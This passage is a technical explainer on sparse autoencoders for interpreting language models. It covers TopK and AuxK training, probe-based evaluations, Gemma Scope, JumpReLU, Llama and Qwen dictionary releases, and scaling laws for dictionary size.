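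Training one autoencoder and choosing k later would be convenient, because nobody knows in advance which k gives the most interpretable latents. Gao and colleagues tried this by testing autoencoders with values of k other than the one used in training. As k increased, the error kept falling slightly past the training value, then got substantially worse, which they compare to overfitting. In the toy case, raising k from 1 to 2 to 3 on the activation (0, −1.2, −1.6) increases the squared error from 0 to 0.92 to 2.73, because each extra latent adds something that does not belong in the reconstruction.

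Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains the autoencoder on more than one value of k at once. If L(k) is the squared error with k active latents, an example of the new loss is:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

For k = 32, the training loss also includes one eighth of the autoencoder's error with 128 active latents. This was enough for reconstruction to improve steadily as k increased over the whole range tested. It also let the researchers replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training without making reconstruction worse, so that a complicated token could have more active latents than a simple one.

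However, Multi-TopK did slightly worse than ordinary TopK at the original k, and the researchers recommended training a separate autoencoder for each k. The ICLR version of the paper omits Multi-TopK.

### Keeping latents alive

TopK does not prevent dead latents by itself. A latent affects the copy only when it is in the top k, so training on the squared error never changes a latent that stays outside the top k. When the researchers took no countermeasures, up to 90% of the 2 million latents in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small were dead.

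They found that two measures accounted for most of the improvement. The first, *tied initialisation*, sets the starting weights. The researchers gave each latent's decoder column a random direction and its encoder row the same direction, so the encoder began as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent therefore began by responding to the same direction that it added to the copy, though training could then change the two separately. Anthropic's April recipe included the same idea. In OpenAI's tests, tied initialisation also substantially reduced the reconstruction error.

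The second measure is an additional loss that the researchers called AuxK. It gives dead latents the task of explaining whatever the live ones have missed:

1. Keep track of which latents are dead.
2. Calculate the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the highest values before TopK, typically 512 of them, and decode them into a copy ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

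Suppose a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 reconstructs the activation (3, 0, 2) as (3, 0, 0), leaving the error (0, 0, 2). A dead latent with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) has the value 1.6 on this activation and decodes to (0, 0.96, 1.28). Subtracting this from the error leaves (0, −0.96, 0.72) and reduces the squared error from 4 to 1.44. Training to reduce the remaining error turns the latent's decoder direction towards (0, 0, 1), which no live latent was supplying here. As the latent becomes more useful, it is more likely to reach the top k on some other token.

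AuxK resembles Anthropic's ghost grads but needs much less computation. It increased compute by only about 10%, because it shares the most computationally intensive step with the main loss. At large scale, the AuxK loss was very occasionally an invalid number, and the researchers then set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

With both measures, 93% of the latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder, or about 15 million, were alive. Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million had roughly 12 million live latents, but the comparison is loose because the subject models, layers and training data all differed. TopK does not explain the low share of dead latents, since the ReLU autoencoders that OpenAI trained for comparison with other remedies for dead latents generally had no more of them than the TopK ones.

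Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that hard cut-offs such as TopK make dead latents more common, which is why they need an extra loss. In an experiment on artificial data whose true directions overlapped heavily, over 95% of TopK's latents died at typical levels of sparsity. About 41% died in their own design, which adjusts the penalty for each latent and adds a second penalty on squared activity. They ran TopK without AuxK, the extra loss OpenAI used, so the result supports the need for such a loss but doesn't show that OpenAI's full method fails.

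### Testing for 61 known concepts

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one, but would reveal no structure. They therefore propose further measures, including two that score latents without anyone having to interpret them.

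The first tests whether the dictionary contains concepts one would expect in a good dictionary. The researchers collected 61 datasets, each dividing examples into two classes.

| Kind of concept | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "credit card" |
| Languages of the European Parliament | 9 | Greek |
| Facts about people | 8 | whether someone is an athlete |
| News topics | 4 | sport |
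| Ethical judgements | 4 | justice |
| Other | 15 | toxic comments, base64, text written by GPT-2 |

For each dataset, they trained a tiny linear probe on every latent separately. The probe sees only one number, the latent's value zᵢ before TopK, and predicts the probability of the first class as σ(wzᵢ + b), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

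−y log σ(wzᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))

Here y is 1 for examples of the first class and 0 for the rest. The dictionary's loss on a dataset is the loss of its best latent, and its overall score is the average over all 61 datasets. Lower scores are better. A probe that always predicted 50% would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers ran this test on both subject models. On GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents generally scored better. Raising k improved scores at first, but they had worsened by k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. TopK generally scored better than ReLU, and both scored much better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

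Gao and colleagues tested autoencoders with about 131,000, 1 million and 16 million latents on GPT-4. They report that the best single coordinates of GPT-4's residual stream had an average loss of 0.600, only a little better than guessing. The autoencoders did better, and their scores improved throughout training even though they were trained without labels. In the largest autoencoder, latents that matched the concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run.

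This is reasonable evidence that the method finds some real concepts. But a single coordinate is a weak baseline, since an ordinary linear probe can use the whole activation. A larger dictionary could also lower the best loss somewhat just by offering more latents, although that cannot explain why a dictionary of fixed size improves during training. Nearly half of the datasets concern two-word phrases or languages, which are not the concepts safety researchers most want to find. OpenAI's researchers call the measure noisy and acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

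### Testing whether latents have narrow effects

The second measure concerns a latent's effect on the output. If a model's computations are sparse, removing one natural feature should greatly change the scores of a few possible next tokens and barely change the rest. Gao and colleagues reported this test only for GPT-2 small.

The researchers ablated one active latent at a time and recorded the change in every vocabulary token's logit at the ablated position and 15 later ones. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the model's predictions, so they subtracted the median change at each position. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each ablation produces about 800,000 numbers.

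To measure how concentrated the changes are, they calculated:

(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₘ|)² / (m(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₘ²))

where v₁ to vₘ are the m changes in the list. With eight changes, of which one is 4 and the rest are 0, the result is 16/(8 × 16), or 12.5%, which is one token out of eight. If all eight changes are 1, it is 64/(8 × 8), or 100%. For 3, 1 and six zeros it is 16/(8 × 10), or 20%.

Latents scored between 10% and 14%, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored 60%, just below the value of about 64% for random numbers. Latents therefore have much narrower effects than coordinates. Their effects are still not narrow in absolute terms, since 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens.

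Dictionaries with more latents or a higher k generally had sparser effects, though the trend with k reversed at k = 512. At that setting, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and they seemed noticeably less interpretable. The best k also depends on the measure, because raising k improved both scores but made latents harder to explain by the tokens that activate them.

### What the latents looked like

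The researchers' impressions of individual latents were more mixed than the scores. Most latents in the GPT-2 small autoencoders seemed interpretable, even when the researchers looked at random activations, not just the strongest. One responded to a token that breaks a repeated pattern, and another to text inside two nested sets of quotation marks. The GPT-4 latents were more complex. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), shows a GPT-4 latent that responded to phrases about people or things being flawed.

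A large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit one consistent meaning. OpenAI also said in its announcement that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations were valid.

OpenAI did much less steering than Anthropic. The researchers used attribution on a GPT-2 small autoencoder with 131,072 latents and quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Clamping the profanity latent to negative values made the model swear significantly less, though it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. The researchers describe no comparable experiment on GPT-4.

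Gao and colleagues list several other weaknesses. They would have preferred to fix the average number of active latents rather than the number on every token. They thought that better optimisation could improve the results, and that researchers needed to learn which measures predict success in practical uses such as steering or detecting anomalies. They also suspected that 64 tokens, or about 50 words, are too few for GPT-4 to show its most interesting behaviour. This may matter for safety, since a plan or a deception that unfolds over a long conversation would not fit.

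### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published its training code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for viewing latents from both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Outsiders can therefore rerun much of the work on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, hosts one of these autoencoders on its page *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, with 131,072 latents and the same 64-token passages.

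OpenAI did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders could look at its latents but could not run it on their own text or use it for steering. Willison's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* quotes a notice from the viewer that only 65,536 latents were available, about 0.4% of the 16 million. The sample texts came from The Pile instead of OpenAI's internal training data. The most interesting latent Willison found seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about one's prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty.

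## What did Google DeepMind and others build in the same period?

Google DeepMind trained hundreds of smaller dictionaries on Gemma 2, a family of open models, rather than one very large dictionary on a flagship product, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. It released the whole collection, called Gemma Scope, for free in August 2024. Other groups published similar collections for the Llama and Qwen models.

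### Many open dictionaries instead of one large one

Gemma 2 is an open-weight research release, so anyone can download the model and run it under Google's terms of use. Its largest version has 27 billion parameters, and it is not a flagship product like Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. Gemma Scope therefore provides little evidence about whether sparse autoencoders work on the most capable models.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain the choice in *Gemma Scope*. Training a full set of autoencoders costs too much for most researchers outside industry, and the largest existing ones covered a single layer of models that outsiders could not run. To trace how a model reaches an answer in several steps, researchers need autoencoders at every layer. Anthropic lacked these when its Kobe Bryant experiment produced only a list of latents.

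| Gemma 2 model | Layers | Latents per dictionary, every layer | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 26 | 16,384 and 65,536 | 1,048,576, at three layers |
| 9B | 42 | 16,384 and 131,072 | 1,048,576, at three layers |
| 27B | 46 | none | 131,072, at three layers |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 42 | none | 131,072, at three layers |

The team trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models: the residual stream, the output of the MLP layer, and the output of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The million-latent autoencoders, and all those for the last two models in the table, cover only the residual stream.

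Gemma Scope contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different numbers of active latents. Together the 400 have more than 30 million latents, close to the total in Anthropic's largest dictionary, though many probably duplicate one another across layers and widths. The largest Gemma Scope dictionary is only the size of Anthropic's smallest. Even so, the project used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

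The team also trained dictionaries of six sizes, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, at one middle layer of each of the two smaller models. Researchers can use them to study how a latent splits into several as the dictionary grows, as Anthropic's base64 latent did in 2023.

The autoencoders worked better on some kinds of text than others. When the team replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the model's loss rose least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the multilingual text fared worst because the training text was mostly English.

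### Gated autoencoders

Gemma Scope uses a design that Google DeepMind developed in two steps during 2024. Both steps address a weakness of the basic autoencoder. Its encoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strong each one is. The L1 penalty helps select the active latents but makes the strength estimates too low, an effect called shrinkage.

In April, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the two jobs to separate parts of the encoder:

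1. The gate calculates a score for each latent, g = E(x − c) + b. A latent is active only if its score is above zero.
2. The magnitude path uses the same encoder directions, but with its own scale and bias for each latent, and applies ReLU to get a strength.
3. Active latents take the strength from the magnitude path, and all others are set to zero.
4. The decoder builds the copy x̂ from these values as usual.

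Because the two paths share their directions, the design adds only two numbers per latent.

Training the gate is harder. It switches abruptly between off and on, so a small change to its weights usually changes nothing, and training gets no signal about which way to move them. The team solved this by also using the gate's scores directly in the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + … + ReLU(gₙ)) + ‖x − x̂₍g₎‖²

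Here x̂₍g₎ is a second reconstruction of the activation, which the decoder makes from the positive gate scores. The L1 penalty lowers the scores, while the last term raises the scores of latents that help reconstruct the activation. The last term does not update the decoder, so the shrunken scores cannot distort the dictionary's directions.

The second copy increases training compute by up to 50%, so the researchers gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. They tested both designs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, and Gemma-7B. At many sites, the Gated autoencoder needed half as many active latents as the ReLU autoencoder to recover the same share of the loss.

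Shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. On the one-layer model, the researchers took a trained ReLU autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and bias for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap between it and the Gated autoencoder. The Gated autoencoder must therefore have learned better directions as well. This fits OpenAI's finding that correcting the values of a ReLU autoencoder did not make it perform as well as TopK.

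Gated sparse autoencoders did not produce clearly more interpretable latents. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from, scoring them 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### JumpReLU and the learned threshold

A Gated autoencoder with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to a simpler one, in which each latent has a single value and a threshold. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this simpler version directly. Its activation function, JumpReLU, works on the encoder's output p = Ex + b:

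zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold θᵢ is a positive number learned separately for each latent during training. Values below it become zero, and values above it stay unchanged.

The toy autoencoder with six latents shows why this helps. For the activation (3, 0, 2), the encoder's products include 3 and 2, which both belong in the copy. For (0, −1.2, −1.6), they include 2, which also belongs, and two values of 0.96 that do not.

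| Encoder | Squared error on (3, 0, 2) | Squared error on (0, −1.2, −1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 2 | 1 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 4 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0 | 0.92 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold 1 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU removes the spurious values without lowering the correct ones, and it can keep two latents in the first case and one in the second.

Real latents also need different thresholds. A latent whose direction overlaps with many common features will often receive spurious values, so it needs a high threshold to screen them out. A latent with little interference can use a lower threshold and detect its feature even when it is weakly present.

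The loss penalises the number of active latents, L0, instead of their total activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0

Each active latent now adds λ to the loss whether it is weak or strong, so the penalty does not shrink it. But the thresholds have the same problem as the gate. For almost every token, moving a threshold slightly has no effect, because the latent's value is too far from it.

Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change with the threshold, because raising the threshold switches the latent off on tokens where its value was only just high enough. The researchers estimate this effect from tokens where the value falls within a narrow window around the threshold, using a technique called a straight-through estimator. If switching the latent off on those tokens would add more than λ to the squared error, the threshold should fall; otherwise it should rise.

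Suppose λ is 0.1 and the toy autoencoder's thresholds are just below 0.96. On the second activation, switching off latent 5 would cut the squared error from 2.73 to 0.92 and lower the sparsity penalty by 0.1, so its threshold should rise. If latent 3 had a threshold just below 2, switching it off on the first activation would add 4 to the error, so its threshold should fall.

The team compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. For the same number of active latents, JumpReLU consistently damaged the model's predictions less than Gated, and did as well as TopK or slightly better. It also took less compute to train, because it doesn't need Gated's second copy of the decoder or TopK's search for the largest values. Few of its latents stopped activating, even without an extra loss to revive them.

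The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement". The study did not include plain ReLU autoencoders, so the evidence that JumpReLU beats them is indirect, based on earlier results for Gated and TopK. Five raters who judged 405 latents found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than Gated that were active on over 10% of tokens. These frequently active latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents.

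### Do the dictionaries transfer to chat models?

Google DeepMind trained most of Gemma Scope on *base* models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then train a base model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. A dictionary that stopped working after this further training would be little help in studying the models people talk to.

Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders trained on a base model work on its instruction-tuned version. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with autoencoders trained on the base model and with others trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base autoencoders increased the model's loss by almost as little as the instruction-tuned ones did.

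The gap was wider when the team measured reconstruction error instead. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, but also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, dictionaries trained on the base model would miss the features that distinguish an assistant from a text predictor, and missing them would barely affect the average loss.

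The comparison was also not a demanding test, because the instruction-tuned autoencoders had learned from ordinary documents wrapped in chat markers and had seen no real conversations either. Downstream loss is hard to interpret on users' prompts, where substituting a base autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes lowered it, probably because instruction tuning does not teach a model to predict what users will write. The trial supports the limited conclusion that base dictionaries capture most of what a chat model uses to predict its own replies.

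### Autoencoders for Llama models

Two months after Gemma Scope, *Llama Scope* (2024) provided a similar set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The set contains 256 autoencoders covering all 32 layers, which its developers trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. They trained so many for reasons similar to Google DeepMind's. Tracing a calculation requires autoencoders at several sites, and studying very rare features or the splitting of latents requires autoencoders of several sizes.

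Goodfire, an interpretability company, focused on chat models and steering. In September 2024 it opened a website where visitors could steer Llama 3 8B. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) reports that Goodfire trained its autoencoder on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, after experimenting with various datasets.

Goodfire later published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, starting from Anthropic's April recipe. Neuronpedia dates the 70B release to February 2025. Each autoencoder covers a single layer of the instruction-tuned model. The 8B autoencoder covers layer 19 and has 91 active latents per token, and the 70B autoencoder covers layer 50 and has 121. Llama 3.3 70B was much larger than any model in Gemma Scope.

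Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B autoencoder and 3.5% from the 70B one because they were dead or harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which appear in the real conversations used for training. Goodfire also found that narrower dictionaries with fewer active latents were better for steering, though it expected them to be worse for classifying text. It has since withdrawn its steering website and programming interface, according to a note it added in February 2026.

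### Later releases: Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It covers every layer of all five sizes, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries with up to a million.

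McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the chat-model autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* by continuing to train the base model's autoencoders on conversations. The prompts came from public chat datasets and the replies from the matching Gemma model. This change corrects the main weakness of the 2024 trial.

They also added a penalty for latents that are active too often, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Another change lets researchers set a target for the average number of active latents while the number still varies from token to token, as OpenAI's researchers had wanted. A further addition, Matryoshka training, requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this helps prevent narrow latents from activating in place of broad ones in some cases.

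The largest addition is a set of tools for following a calculation from layer to layer. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, instead of reconstructing one activation as an autoencoder does, so its latents describe what the layer does. A *crosscoder* reads several layers at once, so a feature spread across them can have a single latent. Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas, but their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models. On one example prompt, they accounted for the model's prediction with fewer latents than ordinary transcoders did.

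By then, after disappointing results on practical tasks earlier in 2025, the team had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new designs than about tracing calculations and debugging strange behaviour.

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba was more optimistic, and in May 2026 it released *Qwen-Scope*, which covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters. Two of these are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *Qwen-Scope* has two autoencoders per layer, 544 in total, each with 32,000 to 128,000 latents. They use TopK with 50 or 100 active latents and OpenAI's extra loss for dead latents. Almost all of the autoencoders have a negligible number of dead latents.

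The Qwen team wanted to use latents to develop models as well as to study them. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers ranked the latents by activity, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. They also added a training loss that discourages such latents from activating at the wrong time. To reduce endless repetition, they amplified repetition latents to produce examples of it, which are otherwise rare, and trained the model against them. They also compared benchmarks by which latents their questions activate, reasoning that two benchmarks that activate largely the same latents probably measure the same abilities.

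Open releases have also let outsiders test claims about the dictionaries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope.

### The three laboratories compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main release | May 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Subject model | Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model | GPT-4, a production model | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B), open-weight models |
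| Layers | One, about halfway through | One, five sixths of the way through | All layers of 2B and 9B, three of 27B |
| Largest dictionary | 34 million latents, about 12 million of them live | 16 million latents, about 15 million of them live | 1 million latents |
| Activation function | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty |
| What outsiders could inspect | Selected latents with sample texts, and a steered model for 24 hours | A viewer for 65,536 GPT-4 latents, plus training code and full autoencoders for GPT-2 small | All the autoencoders and the subject models |

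## What do the scaling laws predict, and how large would a complete dictionary be?

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts loss from quantities such as compute or the number of latents. Researchers fit it to small training runs and use it to plan large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that loss falls predictably as autoencoders grow, and thought even their largest dictionaries were probably far from complete.

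Most of these formulas are *power laws*, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.5, quadrupling compute halves the loss.

### Anthropic's law for compute

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Anthropic went through its data only once, so more steps also meant more data. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with many combinations of latent count and training steps and looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget.

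The loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also grew as approximate power laws. If both grew at the same rate, 100 times as much compute would allow 10 times as many of each. In Anthropic's results, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, though the team warned that the balance might change at larger compute budgets.

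The loss in this law is Anthropic's training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The team used it as a proxy for dictionary quality because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. But it had little confidence that this was the best measure, or that λ = 5 was the best weight.

### OpenAI's three laws

Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents, so their scaling laws predict only reconstruction error. They began with the approach from Anthropic's April update (2024) and looked for the lowest error at each compute budget. On GPT-4, the error again followed a power law, except in the smallest autoencoders.

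"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" calls it "arguably unprincipled" to train autoencoders to the lowest reconstruction error that a compute budget allows. People train a language model for its predictions, so they want a lower loss. They train an autoencoder for its latents, and they already have the activations it reconstructs. A larger dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents, because the choice of which latents are active carries more information. There are about 2^522 ways to choose 32 latents from a million, and about 2^650 ways to choose them from 16 million.

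OpenAI therefore fitted another law to autoencoders trained until the error had almost stopped falling. This law gives the lowest reconstruction error its method can achieve with n latents, regardless of how much compute training takes. The number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder this far grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. The researchers thought the ideal amount of training in practice would lie between the two approaches.

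The third law covers both the number of latents, n, and the number of active latents, k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

For GPT-4, the fitted values are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to:

L(n, 32) = 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.199

The error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but extra latents cannot bring it below 0.199, because that term does not depend on n.

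| Latents | Error above the floor | Floor | Predicted normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 2^24 (about 16 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 2^30 (about 1 billion) | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| 2^40 (about 1 trillion) | 0.016 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

Going from 1 million to 16 million latents removes more than a third of the error above the floor, but only 16% of the total error. Halving the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. The figure for 16 million assumes full training, which was too expensive for OpenAI's largest autoencoder. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any size OpenAI trained, so they only illustrate what the formula implies.

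Raising k also lowers the error, and it takes less compute than adding latents. With k = 128, the law predicts an error of 0.28 for a million latents, lower than for 16 million latents with k = 32. But each activation then has four times as many active latents to interpret. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so the law only applies when k is small.

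OpenAI also compared subject models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With k held at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. A dictionary large enough for one model will therefore probably be too small for a more capable successor.

### Why the error has a floor

Gao and colleagues included a floor on reconstruction error in their formulas because the fit was substantially worse without it. They had not expected one, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly.

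Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise. A dictionary reuses the same directions on many tokens, but noise has no recurring directions to learn. To test the effect on the scaling law, the researchers trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's residual stream. The error fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small's real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for the real activations and about 34 million times as many for the noise. Error from noise would therefore look nearly constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

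This shows that noise could produce a floor, but not that GPT-4's activations contain enough noise to do so. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the floor arises because activations lie on curved surfaces. A small set of latents can only combine into flat pieces, and a curved surface bends away from any flat piece, as a globe does from a ruler laid against it.

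They tested this idea on 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they fitted a version of OpenAI's joint law and measured the geometry of the activations. The benefit of adding latents varied between layers, and in the 9B model a single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of this variation. For layers left out of the fit, curvature also predicted the results better than depth in the network did.

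In real models, curvature tends to rise with *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally. The researchers therefore built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied separately. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, at least on surfaces with seven or more dimensions. Curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

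This is good evidence that curvature can cause a floor, but the evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers could estimate floors at only six Gemma layers, because most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes, which is too few. At those six layers, the floors were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher. The amount of training also differed between Gemma Scope's larger and smaller dictionaries, which may affect the fitted rates.

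The layer-by-layer results also suggest that OpenAI's law overstates the benefit of extra latents in other parts of a model. In Gemma, extra latents helped relatively little in the middle layers and more about five sixths of the way through, which is where OpenAI trained on GPT-4. If Claude 3 Sonnet is similar, the middle layer Anthropic chose is harder to improve by adding latents.

Other recent fits also include a floor. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the joint law to predict the error when only the first part of a reordered dictionary is used, and its floor also falls as k rises. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents. In their fit, even an unlimited dictionary with unlimited data would explain only 76% of the variance,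 which implies a floor of about 0.24. This is close to OpenAI's 0.20 for GPT-4, but they extrapolated their figure from dictionaries of at most 131,072 latents.

### Which concepts the dictionaries missed

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a dictionary contained particular concepts, because a low error does not show which concepts it contains. They gave Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

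Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in its largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The method could have missed a latent that ranked below the top five or had a poor explanation. A dictionary can also represent something without a dedicated latent, because several latents can identify it together. In the paper's example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

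To find out which concepts get a latent, the researchers tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the training data. This works badly for a few words that have other meanings, such as "lead".

The dictionaries nearly always had a latent for common concepts but usually lacked one for rare concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, this was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. Adjusting for the number of live latents made the curves relating frequency to inclusion nearly coincide for all three dictionaries.

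By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A language model could still learn such a concept well, because the concept would appear about 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training text.

The rule fits a simple theory of how autoencoders use their latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) start with features that are either present or absent, so one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary of n latents covers the n most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+a), the error from the features left out is proportional to n^−a, a power law.

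OpenAI's exponent for k = 32 would correspond to frequencies that fall as i^−1.16, which is close to Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the i-th most frequent item is about 1/i as frequent as the first. Templeton and colleagues had also speculated about a link to Zipf's law. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a theorem to reach a similar conclusion, that under certain conditions on the data, larger dictionaries recover more of a model's basic features, starting with the most common.

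### How compute grows with the dictionary

Rare concepts also require more data. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times before an autoencoder learns it, a concept 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many tokens. On this assumption, Templeton and colleagues concluded that training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features learned. OpenAI's measurements suggest slower growth, as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. The growth rate affects compute, which depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens.

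| Increase in latents | Increase in compute if tokens grow as n | Increase in compute if tokens grow as n^0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 times | about 45 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | about 2,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | about 89,000 times |

Gao and colleagues say that the number of tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of latents indefinitely. With 100 times as many latents and only 20 times as many tokens, each latent is active on a fifth as many tokens on average. Eventually each latent would have almost no tokens to learn from.

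The two estimates also measure different things. OpenAI recorded when the total error stopped falling noticeably, and very rare concepts contribute little to that total. For a complete dictionary, which must include them, proportional growth seems the safer assumption.

Koriagin and colleagues provide some evidence for proportional growth by separating the number of different activations from the total amount of training. They stored a set of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on it repeatedly, keeping the total at up to 1.28 billion. At that largest total, the number of different activations needed for near-best reconstruction doubled with each doubling of the dictionary:

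| Latents | Different activations needed | Passes through the stored set |
|---|---|---|
| about 16,000 | 20 million | 64 |
| about 32,000 | 40 million | 32 |
| about 64,000 | 80 million | 16 |
| about 128,000 | 160 million | 8 |

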